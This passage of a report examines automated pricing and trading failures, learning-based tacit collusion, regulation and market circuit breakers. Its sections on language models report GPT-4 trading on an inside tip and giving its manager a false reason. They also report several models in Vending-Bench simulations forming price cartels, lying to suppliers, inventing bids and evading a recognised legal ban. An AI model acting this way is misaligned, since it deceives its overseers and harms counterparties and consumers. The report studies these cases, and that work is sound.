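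The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first case under a rule on brokers' access to the markets. Announcing the penalty, an SEC official said that brokers should ask what would happen if each component malfunctioned. If Knight had asked this about SMARS in 2011, it would have found that nothing would stop SMARS if it malfunctioned.

SMARS ran Power Peg because it was following a flag, not because Power Peg scored better than an alternative. The failure was therefore not an optimizer's switch to the nearest unblocked strategy, though a new failure after a series of narrow repairs can look like one. The fault in Power Peg dated from 2005, six years before the test-data error, and would have caused the same losses in 2012 even if Knight had never repaired the other system.

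A repair can cause the next failure, even without any search. The Chicago Fed interviewed one firm that had lost control of its algorithms twice. The second incident came from a bug introduced while fixing the code that caused the first.

Narrow repairs also work better against unrelated bugs than against an optimizer. Suppose a firm has 20 unrelated bugs, each with a 5 percent chance of causing an accident in a given year. It can expect one accident a year. Fixing one bug lowers that to 0.95 and doesn't make the other bugs more likely to cause accidents. Now suppose an optimizer runs every day and can choose among 20 profitable loopholes. If the firm closes the most profitable one, the optimizer uses the second most profitable the next day, and the firm will have a problem every day until it has closed all 20.

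The bugs are still a serious problem because most firms do not know how many they have. The Chicago Fed found that out-of-control algorithms were more common than it had expected. Among those it interviewed, every exchange and two-thirds of the firms that traded with their own money had experienced at least one, and the causes showed no clear pattern.

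## Pricing and trading programs that learn their own strategies

Unlike the programs at Knight, the fund company and the two booksellers, some newer pricing and trading programs compare the results of different actions. Developers give them a goal, usually profit, and the programs try different prices or trades and repeat the ones that earn the most.

The main worry is that such programs will settle on supracompetitive prices, meaning prices higher than competition would produce. Sellers who agree to charge such prices form a cartel, which is illegal in most countries. But sellers can also keep prices high without an agreement, because each expects a price cut would only start a price war. Economists call this tacit collusion, and it is usually legal.

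### How Q-learning works

Most research on this question uses Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. The program keeps a table with a row for each situation it can face and a column for each action it can take. The entry *Q*(*s*, *a*) is its current estimate of the present and future profit from taking action *a* in situation *s* and then choosing the action with the highest estimate in each later situation. Later profits count for less, so with a discount factor δ of 0.95, a dollar earned next period counts as 95 cents.

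After each action the program updates one entry:

*Q*ₜ₊₁(*s*, *a*) = (1 − α) *Q*ₜ(*s*, *a*) + α [π + δ max *Q*ₜ(*s*′, *a*′)]

Here π is the profit the program just earned, *s*′ is the new situation, and the maximum is the highest entry in the row for that situation. The learning rate α determines how much weight the new experience gets.

Suppose two sellers have both been charging 1.78 (in arbitrary units), and one seller's program has an entry of 6.40 for cutting its price to 1.62. It tries the cut and earns 0.354. If the rival usually answers such a cut with one of its own, the best entry for the new situation will be fairly low, say 6.20. With a learning rate of 0.15, the entry for the price cut falls to

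0.85 × 6.40 + 0.15 × (0.354 + 0.95 × 6.20) ≈ 6.38.

If the rival usually kept its price up, the best entry for the new situation might be 6.44, and the entry for the cut would rise to about 6.41. The program can therefore learn to avoid price cuts that lead to price wars, even though its code contains nothing about price wars.

A program that always picked the highest entry might never try some alternatives, so Q-learning programs also choose some actions at random. In most pricing studies, this exploration decreases over time.

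### A simulated market with two sellers

The best-known experiment is by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Two Q-learning programs each sold one product and set their prices simultaneously in each period. Each could choose from 15 prices and could see what both sellers had charged in the previous period. Each program therefore had a table of 3,375 entries, one for each of the 15 prices in each of the 225 (15 × 15) possible situations.

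Each unit cost 1 to supply. If the two prices were *p*₁ and *p*₂, the first seller's share of the potential customers was

*q*₁ = e^(4(2 − *p*₁)) / (1 + e^(4(2 − *p*₁)) + e^(4(2 − *p*₂))),

where the 1 in the denominator stands for customers who buy nothing. If each seller simply picks the best price given the other's, both end up at about 1.47 and earn 0.223 per period. If they act like a single monopolist, both charge about 1.92 and earn 0.338.

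Calvano and colleagues measured how far the programs got from competition towards monopoly:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

A Δ of 0 means full competition and a Δ of 1 means full monopoly. If both sellers charge 1.78, for example, each earns 0.322 and Δ is about 0.87.

"Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion" (Calvano et al., 2020) simulated competing pricing programs with 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed, running 1,000 sessions for each. Each session ran until the programs' strategies had not changed for 100,000 periods. For every combination, average profit was 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. The programs did not communicate, and nobody had instructed them to collude.

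Calvano and colleagues then changed the market in various ways, keeping to one combination of learning settings.

| Market | Average Δ |
|---|---|
| Two sellers | 0.85 |
| Three sellers | 0.64 |
| Four sellers | 0.56 |
| Two sellers, 100 possible prices | 0.70 |
| Two sellers, large random changes in demand | 0.70 |
| A rival that enters and leaves at random | below 0.60 |
| Two sellers who mostly ignore the future (δ = 0.35) | 0.16 |

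The figures for three and four sellers are striking because early laboratory experiments with people rarely found tacit collusion among three sellers and almost never among four, though some later experiments found more of it. In the last row, the sellers mostly ignore the future, so fear of a price war can't hold prices up. Δ there was close to the 0.12 that could arise just because the exact competitive price was not among the 15 options. Programs that had no record of past prices, and so could not respond to a price cut, also set nearly competitive prices.

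### What happened after a price cut

High prices alone do not prove collusion, since programs that learn poorly might have failed to find a lower price that would earn more. Calvano and colleagues therefore waited until the programs' strategies had stabilized, then forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The rival cut its price in the next period, and both prices then rose back to the old level, usually within five to seven periods. The researchers call this response a punishment, though the word should not suggest that the program intended anything.

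The demand formula shows why the price cut is unprofitable. When both sellers charge 1.78, cutting to 1.62 raises a seller's profit from 0.322 to 0.354. In the next period, the rival charges about 1.54. If the first seller does the same, each earns about 0.252. The seller that cut its price therefore gains 0.032 in the first period and loses 0.070 in the second, with further losses while prices recover. The forced cut left the seller worse off in more than 95 percent of sessions, typically by 3 to 4 percent of its discounted profits.

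After a small price cut, both programs dropped their prices below the cut price. Calvano and colleagues argue that this makes sense as a punishment, and that a system merely drifting back to its usual price after a disturbance would not do it.

### Punishment or poor exploration

Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel examined how the same type of program works in 2022 and saw no immediate reason for alarm. Abada and Lambin concluded in 2023 that high prices can result from too little exploration rather than from sophisticated strategy. On this account, the programs settle on a high price partly by accident and stop experimenting before finding a more profitable strategy.

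*Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) reports that programs that explore enough do not collude. Other researchers have obtained high prices from programs that keep no record of past prices and so could not punish a rival for cutting its price.

In the most thorough test, *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026), Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used. They got similarly high prices and the same response to a forced price cut. They then ran further tests with learning turned off, so that each program just followed its finished table.

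Researchers forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level. Its rival responded by cutting its own price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, and both prices then returned to their previous levels. A seller trying to discourage undercutting would have little reason to cut its price when a rival raises theirs.

They also mapped what each pair would do from all 225 possible situations. In 914 pairs, every situation eventually led back to the same prices, so prices were bound to return after a cut, even without any special response to it. Calvano and colleagues had already reported that 92 percent of their sessions behaved this way, but they took it as evidence that the programs could reliably restart cooperation.

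In a third test, each program faced a scripted rival that charged a high price until the program undercut it, then charged the competitive price forever. About 77 percent of the programs undercut the rival within four periods, permanently ending the high prices. Programs that had learned to sustain profitable high prices would presumably not have undercut it.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the best plan against each program's finished table. A one-period price cut lost money in 92 percent of pairs, as in the original study. But a seller that could plan many periods ahead, including how to respond to the rival's reaction, would have earned 17.5 percent more on average. They conclude that prices stayed high because neither program ever tried the more profitable plans.

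That figure is hard to reconcile with the original study, which found that both programs played a best response in about half of the sessions and that very little could be gained by exploiting them. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the original calculation covered only one departure at a time. Their programs also trained for a fixed two million periods instead of until they settled. When they retrained five pairs by the original stopping rule, the possible gain fell to 10.4 percent. Five pairs is a small sample, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

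There are still some good arguments for the collusion interpretation. Prices fell when sellers cared less about the future, which fits a threat of retaliation better than an accident. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) derives conditions under which Q-learning sellers keep prices high without any punishment, and others under which they use a "grim trigger", a permanent punishment for any price cut. Both explanations could therefore be right in different markets. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) disputes the assumption that sellers who reach high prices without threats must be using bad algorithms that a sensible firm would replace.

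Customers pay the high price whether the programs sustain it by retaliating against price cuts or haven't searched enough to find that undercutting is profitable. The cause matters more for predicting what better programs would do. If it is retaliation, a stronger optimizer may well sustain high prices more reliably. If it is too little searching, one stronger optimizer would undercut its rival and take the extra profit. Two stronger optimizers are harder to predict, because each could also learn how the other responds.

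### How long learning takes

The programs that Calvano and colleagues tested needed about 850,000 periods to settle on their strategies at the midpoint of the settings tried. If each seller changed its price once a minute, that would take about 19 months. At one change an hour, it would take 97 years, and few businesses would tolerate random prices for that long.

Prices began to rise well before the programs finished learning, and a firm could train its program first in a simulation, where the whole process takes a few seconds of computing time. But the programs learn to coordinate with one particular partner. When Calvano and colleagues matched trained programs with new partners, Δ fell from 0.85 to about 0.20. It then recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time, because the programs were still learning. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso turned learning off and found that prices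 fell about 80 percent of the way back to the competitive level and stayed there.

Training in advance therefore helps less than it might seem, although a tenth of 19 months is only about two months. Programs can learn much faster in financial markets, where they can interact millions of times in a few days.

Automated pricing is common, but it is unclear whether firms use learning programs like these. Calvano and colleagues cite a study of about 1,600 best-selling products on Amazon, which found that more than a third of the vendors had automated their prices by 2015. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* notes that there is no evidence that Q-learning is an especially important or widespread method. Many of Amazon's sellers probably use fixed rules like those of the two booksellers.

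### German petrol stations

The best evidence from a real market comes from Germany, where pricing software became widely available to petrol stations in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) examined whether stations that adopted it earned higher margins (the price of fuel minus its wholesale cost).

The researchers had no list of stations that used the software, so they inferred adoption from how prices behaved. They looked for sudden, lasting changes in signs of automation, such as how often a station changed its price. Most of these changes came around the time the software went on general sale, which suggests that the method worked reasonably well.

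Stations that adopt the software may differ from those that don't. For example, an owner might buy it when local business is improving and margins would have risen anyway. The researchers therefore used adoption by a brand's headquarters to predict adoption by its stations. A head office's decision for hundreds of stations is less likely to depend on business in any one town.

In a 2020 version of the study, Assad reported that adopting the software raised margins by 9 percent, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with exactly two stations, margins did not change when only one station adopted it, but rose by 28 percent when both did. On a margin of 8 cents a litre, a 28 percent rise would add about 2 cents to the price drivers paid per litre.

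This pattern is good evidence that the software weakened competition. If the software had simply predicted demand better, stations with no competitors should also have gained from it, as should stations whose competitors had not adopted it.

The study does not show how competition weakened. The programs may have learned to avoid price wars, but software following a fixed rule would also make price cuts pointless if it matched a rival's cuts within minutes. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), by two of the researchers, also discusses a "hub and spoke" arrangement, in which competitors coordinate through the supplier of the software they all use. The researchers knew of no direct evidence that any petrol brand or software firm had broken competition law.

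### Collusion and spoofing in simulated trading

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a financial market in which Q-learning programs trade, each with private information about an asset's value. Such traders face a problem similar to the sellers'. If they all trade heavily on what they know, the price quickly moves to the true value and the profit disappears, so each earns more if they all hold back.

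The programs learned to hold back from trading heavily. When others did little random trading, the programs could detect from the price whether someone had traded too heavily, and they responded by trading heavily themselves. This resembles the punishment that Calvano and colleagues described. When others did a lot of random trading, the price contained too little information for that to work, but the programs still held back because of a bias in how they learned.

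The bias arises because the program stops trying options after bad luck. Suppose a large trade earns 10 on average but varies widely, and a small trade reliably earns 6. If the large trade does very well at first, the program keeps making it and its estimate gradually falls to 10. If the large trade earns only 2 the first few times, the program switches to the small one and may never try the large one again. Because each program corrects its overestimates but not its underestimates, several programs with the same bias can end up trading cautiously at the same time, as if they were coordinated.

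Navinder Sarao deliberately placed misleading sell orders, a practice known as spoofing, but a program can also learn to spoof just by maximising profit. In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) put a simple learning program into a simulated stock market and rewarded it for profit. The program learned that spoofing was the most profitable strategy.

Byrd had also trained a second program to recognise spoofing from examples. When he used this recogniser to lower the learning program's reward for suspicious behaviour, the learning program stopped spoofing and still made money, though less than before. This supports the operations-research view fairly well, because an engineer found the fault in the objective and fixed it. But the simple program had few other ways to manipulate the market, and a more capable one might learn forms of spoofing that the recogniser misses.

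Both experiments were simulations. Learned spoofing can be profitable only if other traders react to the fake orders, as they did in the simulated market. But the order-book evidence from the Sarao case suggests that a program learning in the real futures market might have gained nothing from his type of spoofing.

### Language models that set prices

Q-learning programs start with no knowledge of business and learn over hundreds of thousands of trial periods. A large language model, the type of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could do without those trials because it has already learned from a huge amount of text, including economics textbooks.

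Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested this with OpenAI's GPT-4 in a market much like the one Calvano and colleagues used. In each period, each seller's model received its instructions, recent prices and profits, and its own notes from earlier periods. It then wrote down its plans and chose a price. Within a few hundred periods, the sellers reached prices above the competitive level, although their instructions contained nothing about collusion.

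Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected prices. One version told the models to focus on long-run profit. Another added reminders that undercutting the competitor usually means more sales. Prices were above the competitive level under both versions, but they were higher under the first, where the models' written plans also showed more concern about price wars. A shop owner could easily write the first version without realizing that it would reduce competition.

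Language models can also break rules stated in plain words. In a 2023 experiment by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, GPT-4 managed a simulated share portfolio under pressure to improve its results. It was given an inside tip about a merger and warned that its managers did not approve of insider trading. It often traded on the tip anyway, and then usually gave its manager a different reason for the trade.

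### Price-fixing in simulated vending businesses

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models by having them run businesses, has published the longest series of results on language models as sellers. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year and is scored on its final bank balance. It has to find suppliers, negotiate, order stock and set prices. In another version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can deal with one another.

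Results in 2026 varied from model to model.

| Model | Price-fixing with rivals | Deception |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | Formed a cartel | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May) | Yes, but less than earlier models | None found |
| Claude Fable 5 (June) | The only model in its games to start it | Lied to a supplier |
| Claude Opus 5 (August) | Saw the legal risk, then used a similar form of coordination | Invented supplier bids |
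| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 (September) | None | All three deceived suppliers |

The cartel in February drew wide attention, including from Futurism. In May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported fewer cartels and no deception, although the model also earned less. But Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that Anthropic's next model formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the lab's other business simulations. The model also planned to make a competitor a dependent wholesale customer whose prices it could dictate, and told a supplier about a cheaper quote that did not exist.

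The September tests found no price-fixing, but the three models played only four arena games. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes other misconduct. Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misled suppliers about terms they had already agreed. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of not telling suppliers when they had sent a shipment twice.

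Price-fixing doesn't explain why these businesses succeeded. Opus 5's average balance of $11,182 came from runs with no rival machines, where it couldn't have fixed prices. GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428 without rivals, and it won three of the four arena games without colluding. Deception doesn't guarantee success either, since Opus 5.5 deceived suppliers and earned only $9,235.

These simulations reward only money, and no real customer or supplier lost anything. A model may also behave differently if it treats the exercise as a game. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) cautions that the result does not prove Opus 5 would act the same way in a real business.

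A real deployment failed in nearly the opposite way, because people searched for the loopholes, as Zillow's sellers had. An AI agent ran a small shop in the newsroom of *The Wall Street Journal*, and journalists talked it into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). The agent was too easy to persuade to have been much of a danger to consumers. One shop is very little evidence, but it suggests that simulated suppliers and rivals may be easier to cheat than real ones.

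### What the law covers

In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors to fix prices. Programs that reach high prices separately, without exchanging messages or being instructed to collude, leave nothing that looks like an agreement. Calvano and colleagues write that competition authorities have been lenient towards tacit collusion partly because they think it is very hard for people to achieve, and warn that it may not be so hard for programs.

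Governments have acted mainly against software that several competitors share. In August 2024 the US Department of Justice sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, alleging that it used confidential data from competing landlords to help them align their rents. RealPage agreed to a settlement in November 2025, subject to court approval and without admitting wrongdoing. Under its terms, the software may not use competitors' confidential data when it recommends a rent, and any such data used to train RealPage's models must be at least 12 months old.

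California and New York passed laws on pricing algorithms in October 2025. California's AB 325, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. It prohibits using one as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or pressuring others to adopt the algorithm's recommended prices. It also makes it easier for plaintiffs to get a price-fixing case past its first stage. New York's law covers only rents but is stricter. It bars landlords from setting rents with software that collects and analyses data from several landlords and recommends rents. RealPage challenged the New York law in court in November 2025 on free speech grounds.

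These measures fit the hub-and-spoke arrangement that Clark and Ershov describe. They fit much less well when two sellers each train their own program on public prices. The California law applies to common algorithms, which such sellers would not be using. Even two sellers who bought the same algorithm would violate the law only if they also had an agreement or pressured someone.

Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could test suspicious software by obtaining the programs and running them in a copy of the market, which they can't do with a human manager. But they would need the programs from all the competing sellers, because a program that charges high prices with its usual partner may not do so without it. In the tests by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, the average price was 67 percent of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price when programs played their training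 partners, but only about 16 percent of the way when the same programs faced scripted rivals.

### Tacit coordination as a nearest unblocked strategy

The ban on price-fixing did not influence the prices that the Q-learning programs learned to charge. The programs had no way to send messages and no information about the law, and they would have learned the same prices in a country where cartels were legal. Their tacit collusion therefore doesn't fit Arbital's prediction about nearest unblocked strategies, which concerns an optimizer that would have taken a forbidden route and moves to a similar one because of the ban. It can still look like such a strategy to a regulator, because the law forbids sellers to agree on high prices and the programs charge high prices without agreeing.

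The programs might still have learned to work around a ban that affected their profits. In 28 percent of the sessions that Calvano and colleagues describe in most detail, both programs settled on the same constant price, with an average Δ of 0.87. In another 37 percent, each settled on a different constant price, with an average Δ of 0.86. If a regulator had fined sellers for charging identical prices, a program that lost money to the fine might well have learned to charge a different price from its rival, which was almost as profitable. Nobody seems to have run this experiment, although it would cost little.

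Firms may also look for ways around the law, even when their programs don't. A manager who knows she can't legally call a competitor to agree on prices can try several pricing programs and keep the one with the best margins, without asking why they are so high. The law would still have shaped her choice, even if none of the programs took it into account.

Claude Opus 5 comes closer to the prediction than any other program discussed here. According to TechRepublic's account of the August test, the model recognised that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, then moved to a similar form of coordination. TechRepublic also counted 11 broken truces, so the coordination was not very stable. The evidence comes from one model in a simulation, and a model's written explanation does not always show why it acted as it did. A better test would run the same model many times with and without a legal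 warning, and check whether the warning reduced high prices or only changed how the model reached them.

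## Automatic limits on trading and pricing, and how well they have held

Courts can take years to deal with sellers who keep prices too high, but Knight Capital was losing about $10 million a minute, and a remedy for that type of failure has to act within seconds. Exchanges, regulators and trading firms therefore rely heavily on automatic stops. An automatic stop compares something a program can measure immediately, such as the size of an order or the change in a price over five minutes, with a limit set in advance, without checking whether the trade makes sense.

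### How each limit works

| Limit | Trigger | Action | Reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange pause | A chain of stop orders would push a futures price outside a set range | The exchange halts that contract for a few seconds | Auction |
| Single-stock price bands (Limit Up-Limit Down) | Quotes stay at the edge of the band for 15 seconds | Trading in that share stops for five minutes | Auction, which sets a new reference price |
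| Market-wide circuit breaker | The S&P 500 falls 7, 13 or 20 percent below its previous close | All US share trading stops for 15 minutes, or for the rest of the day at 20 percent | Auction in each share |
| Pre-trade limits (SEC Rule 15c3-5) | An order exceeds the broker's limits on size, price or credit | The broker's system rejects the order | The system checks the next order afresh |
| Kill switch (EU rules) | A person or a monitoring program activates it | The firm cancels its waiting orders | Staff decide when to resume |
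| Trade cancellation | A trade took place far from the market price | An official declares it void | None |
| Minimum and maximum prices in retail software | The calculated price is outside the seller's range | The software charges the nearest allowed price | The calculated price returns to the range |

One of these exchange pauses stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds during the 2010 crash. A month later, exchanges began pausing a large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved 10 percent within five minutes. This rule took effect only after a trade at the bad price. Limit Up-Limit Down, which began replacing it in April 2013, blocks such trades. Moise and Flaherty (2017), in *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Associated Events*, describe how it works.

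Suppose a large company's shares have traded at an average of $40 over the past five minutes. In the middle of the day, its price band extends 5 percent either way, so no exchange may execute a trade below $38 or above $42. If the lowest offer is $38 and nobody will bid that much, trading continues only if, within 15 seconds, buyers accept the offers at $38 or sellers withdraw them. Otherwise the exchange that lists the share pauses trading in it everywhere. A 5 percent band would have blocked the first trades below about $38 when Accenture's shares fell to a penny in 2010.

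The band follows the price. If the share trades at $38 for one minute after four minutes at $40, the average drops to $39.60 and the lower edge moves to $37.62. The bands therefore slow a fall but do not set a minimum price. This is deliberate, because bad news can halve a share's actual value.

The older market-wide circuit breakers date from 1988, when US exchanges introduced them after the Dow Jones index had lost 22.6 percent in one day the previous October. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by a group of exchanges, regulators and trading firms, gives their history. The first trigger was a fall of 250 points, which was then about 12 percent. The exchanges raised it to 350 points in January 1997, but share prices had risen so much that when the Dow fell that far in October, the loss was only 4.5 percent. Trading stopped for half an hour, the Dow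 then lost another 200 points, and the market closed for the day. SEC staff later concluded that the triggers had been much too low, and the exchanges switched to percentage triggers.

In the flash crash, the Dow came within about a percentage point of the new 10 percent trigger. Reaching it would not have halted trading, because that trigger did not apply after 2:30pm and the crash began a few minutes later. In 2012 the exchanges lowered the triggers to their present levels and made the first two apply until 3:25pm.

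The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule that Knight broke, in November 2010. It requires brokers to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, that look wrong in price or size, or that appear to be duplicates. The SEC lets each broker set the specific limits. European Union rules in force since January 2018 require similar checks and a kill switch, which lets a firm cancel all its unfilled orders at once but cannot undo completed trades.

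### One order and five faults

Suppose a firm wants to sell 1,000 shares at about $50 each. Its broker rejects any single order above $1 million, any order priced more than 5 percent from the market price, and all further orders once the firm has traded $5 million in a day.

| Fault | What the program sends | First limit to act |
|---|---|---|
| Three extra zeros | One order for 1,000,000 shares | Order size |
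| Misplaced decimal point | An order to sell 1,000 shares at $5 | Price |
| Lost count, as at Knight | The correct order, again and again | Daily total, after 100 orders |
| Wrong side | An order to buy 1,000 shares | None |
| Wrong valuation | The correct order, though the shares are really worth $52 | None |

Price bands protect other traders from a firm's mistake better than they protect the firm. Without the broker's limits, the exchange's band would still act on the first fault, but only after the sale had pushed the price down to $47.50. By then the firm might have sold a large part of the million shares.

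No limit catches the last two faults, because the orders look normal. One such order costs little, but a program that undervalues every share by 4 percent could lose a lot of money without reaching a limit. In shops, a minimum price near cost would likewise not stop a program from charging 5 percent too little for everything.

### Price bands on 24 August 2015

The price bands had their first severe test on Monday, 24 August 2015. SPY, the fund that follows the S&P 500, opened 5.2 percent below Friday's close. It was down 7.8 percent by 9:35 and back above its opening price by 9:40, according to the SEC staff summary reprinted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*.

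Exchanges halted trading 1,278 times on August 24, 2015. Of these halts, 1,058 were in just 327 exchange-traded products, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Most exchange-traded products are funds that hold shares or other assets and whose own shares trade all day. Arbitrageurs normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its holdings, but they need to know what the holdings are worth, and by 9:35 a.m. the New York Stock Exchange had opened trading in only 38 percent of its S&P 500 companies.

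These late openings do not explain all of the swings, because a fund that follows the Nasdaq 100 also swung violently even though all Nasdaq shares had opened on time. Gerig and Murphy (2016), in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, compared 926 funds and found that both a rush of trading and a loss of liquidity played a part. The quarter of funds with the largest jumps in volume were seven times as likely to pause as the quarter with the smallest, and the quarter with the largest drops in liquidity were five times as likely to pause as the quarter with the smallest. They treated a pause as a sign that a price had moved sharply, so their results do not show whether the pauses made matters worse.

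The affected products averaged more than three halts each. One market participant, quoted in InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24*, thought that five-minute halts were too short for the underlying markets to settle, and that thinly traded shares and funds therefore had to stop again soon after reopening.

The market-wide circuit breaker did not act. SPY's holdings were down 8 percent at current prices, more than the 7 percent trigger, but the official index never showed a fall of more than 5.2 percent. The index used Friday's closing price for each company until its shares opened on the New York exchange. If half of an index by weight has fallen 8 percent and the other half has not opened, the index falls only 4 percent.

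A halt might not have helped much, since SPY recovered within minutes and a 15-minute stop would have lasted longer than the whole plunge. The failure is still instructive because waiting for human traders left an automatic stop working with old prices. The New York exchange opened shares partly by hand, especially on volatile days. Business Recorder reported that the exchange valued its traders because they could step in where algorithms could not, while rivals blamed them for the delays.

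### Four halts in March 2020

In March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, the circuit breaker halted the US stock market four times in eight trading days. On 16 March, the S&P 500 fell 7 percent, enough to trigger a halt, within one second of the opening, before the opening auctions for most of its stocks had finished. The index evidently relied less on old prices than it had in 2015.

Trading in more than 9,000 shares and funds stopped as planned. Coordination with other markets was weaker. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the E-mini trades, did not receive the automatic halt message. Its staff learned of the stock market halt on a conference call and stopped futures trading by hand about a minute later. Traders exchanged roughly 4,400 contracts during these delays. Options exchanges had to cancel about 5,000 trades that reached the reporting system after the halts.

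The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts appeared to calm the market without doing harm. Prices became less volatile after each reopening, and all S&P 500 shares resumed trading within 15 minutes of each halt's end. But the market might have calmed without the halts. It also fell further after them on all four days, and on 16 March it closed down 12 percent.

*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* makes a more careful comparison by measuring changes in one group against changes in another. Volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices rose just after trading resumed, but so did trading volume, and investors bought more of the hardest-hit shares. Investment Executive reports that a study by the exchanges' own trade group also found wider gaps, along with more stable returns and less selling pressure. The halts therefore seem to have done a little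 immediate harm and somewhat more good, though four halts in one month are limited evidence.

### Selling before the halt

The prospect of a halt may cause selling. A fund that has to raise cash by the end of the day cannot risk a closed market, so it may sell at once if the index is down 6 percent. Its sale brings the trigger closer and gives the next fund a reason to hurry. Economists call this the magnet effect.

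China introduced a circuit breaker in January 2016 and dropped it within a week. A 5 percent fall halted trading and a 7 percent fall closed the market for the day, so when trading resumed after the first halt, a small further drop would end it. The American limits of October 1997 had also been too close together, and many people in the industry believed that this had added to the selling. In 2016 an advisory subcommittee to the SEC cited evidence from China that selling had intensified as the market approached the 7 percent limit, and it wanted the first American trigger returned to 10 percent.

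The MWCB Working Group found no sign of a magnet effect at the 7 and 13 percent triggers in March 2020. The index fell 6.07 percent on 11 March and then reversed, and on 16 March it fell 12.18 percent without reaching 13. The only member of the group who had served on the 2016 subcommittee agreed that the trigger could stay at 7 percent.

This evidence is fairly thin. Between the introduction of price bands in 2013 and the group's report, the index fell at least 6 percent on only five days, and on four of those days the fall reached 7 percent. Either a magnet effect or a month of widespread fear could produce that pattern. The group drew no conclusion about the 20 percent trigger, where traders would have the strongest reason to hurry because the market would not reopen that day.

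### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London brokerage meant to sell $58 million of European shares. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units of a share index instead of the field for the order's value. One unit cost about $7,684, so the order came to $444 billion, spread over 349 companies.

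The trader did check the total. The screen should have multiplied the number of units by the index price, but a data feed was unavailable and the software used −1 as the price. The screen therefore showed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected.

| Stage | Value that could still trade |
|---|---|
| The trader enters the basket | $444 billion |
| Fixed limits block 58 of the 349 orders | $196 billion |
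| Closed markets and missing data stop 7 more | $189 billion |
| Controls in the execution algorithm suspend 242 during trading | $24.6 billion |
| **Sold before the trader cancelled the rest** | **$1.4 billion** |

Before any order went out, the trader saw a window with 711 warnings, only 18 of them visible without scrolling. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises large British financial firms, reports in its *Final Notice* (2024) that 65 of these were blocks that nobody on the desk could override. The trader overrode all the others without scrolling down. One of the overridden warnings should have shown the basket's total value but listed it as unavailable. A second window then showed the correct total of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

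The London desk had a fixed limit of $2 billion for each company's shares but none for the basket as a whole. The remaining 291 orders averaged less than $700 million, so they passed. Citigroup's New York desk had limited the size of whole baskets since 2013, and its 2022 limit of $4 billion would have blocked the entire basket if London had used it.

Another control suspended an order if the share price had moved too far since the order arrived. Citigroup had raised this threshold from 5 to 15 percent in March 2020, when markets were unusually volatile, and did not review it again for two years. The control suspended only eight orders.

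The people responsible for monitoring the trading did no better. The team responsible was on leave, and its replacements did not act on 284 alerts about large orders. They were phoning other desks and reading the news to find out why European shares were falling. A second team's software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team sent an email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order and followed up four hours later.

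The trader noticed a strange position at 9:07, found the mistake and, after several attempts, cancelled the order at 9:10:30. At the average rate that morning, the firm sold about $350 million of shares in those three and a half minutes. A broad index of European shares outside the UK had fallen just over 4 percent, and Citigroup lost $48 million. In 2024 the FCA fined it £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million.

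The basket sale was 24 times as large as the trader had intended, but automatic limits and missing data had stopped about 94 percent of the mistaken order without human help. People reviewing the order had several chances to stop all of it, and missed every one before 9:07. A confirmation window is a form of analyst review, but it does little good if staff have learned to click through it, as they will when trading software produces hundreds of warnings at once.

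Within two weeks, Citigroup added a $4 billion limit on baskets in London, cut the limit for each company to $250 million and restored the 5 percent threshold. These limits would catch the same error. The basket limit would still allow a $3 billion basket entered in place of a $58 million one, because the firm sometimes has good reasons to trade that much, but one of the other limits might stop the order.

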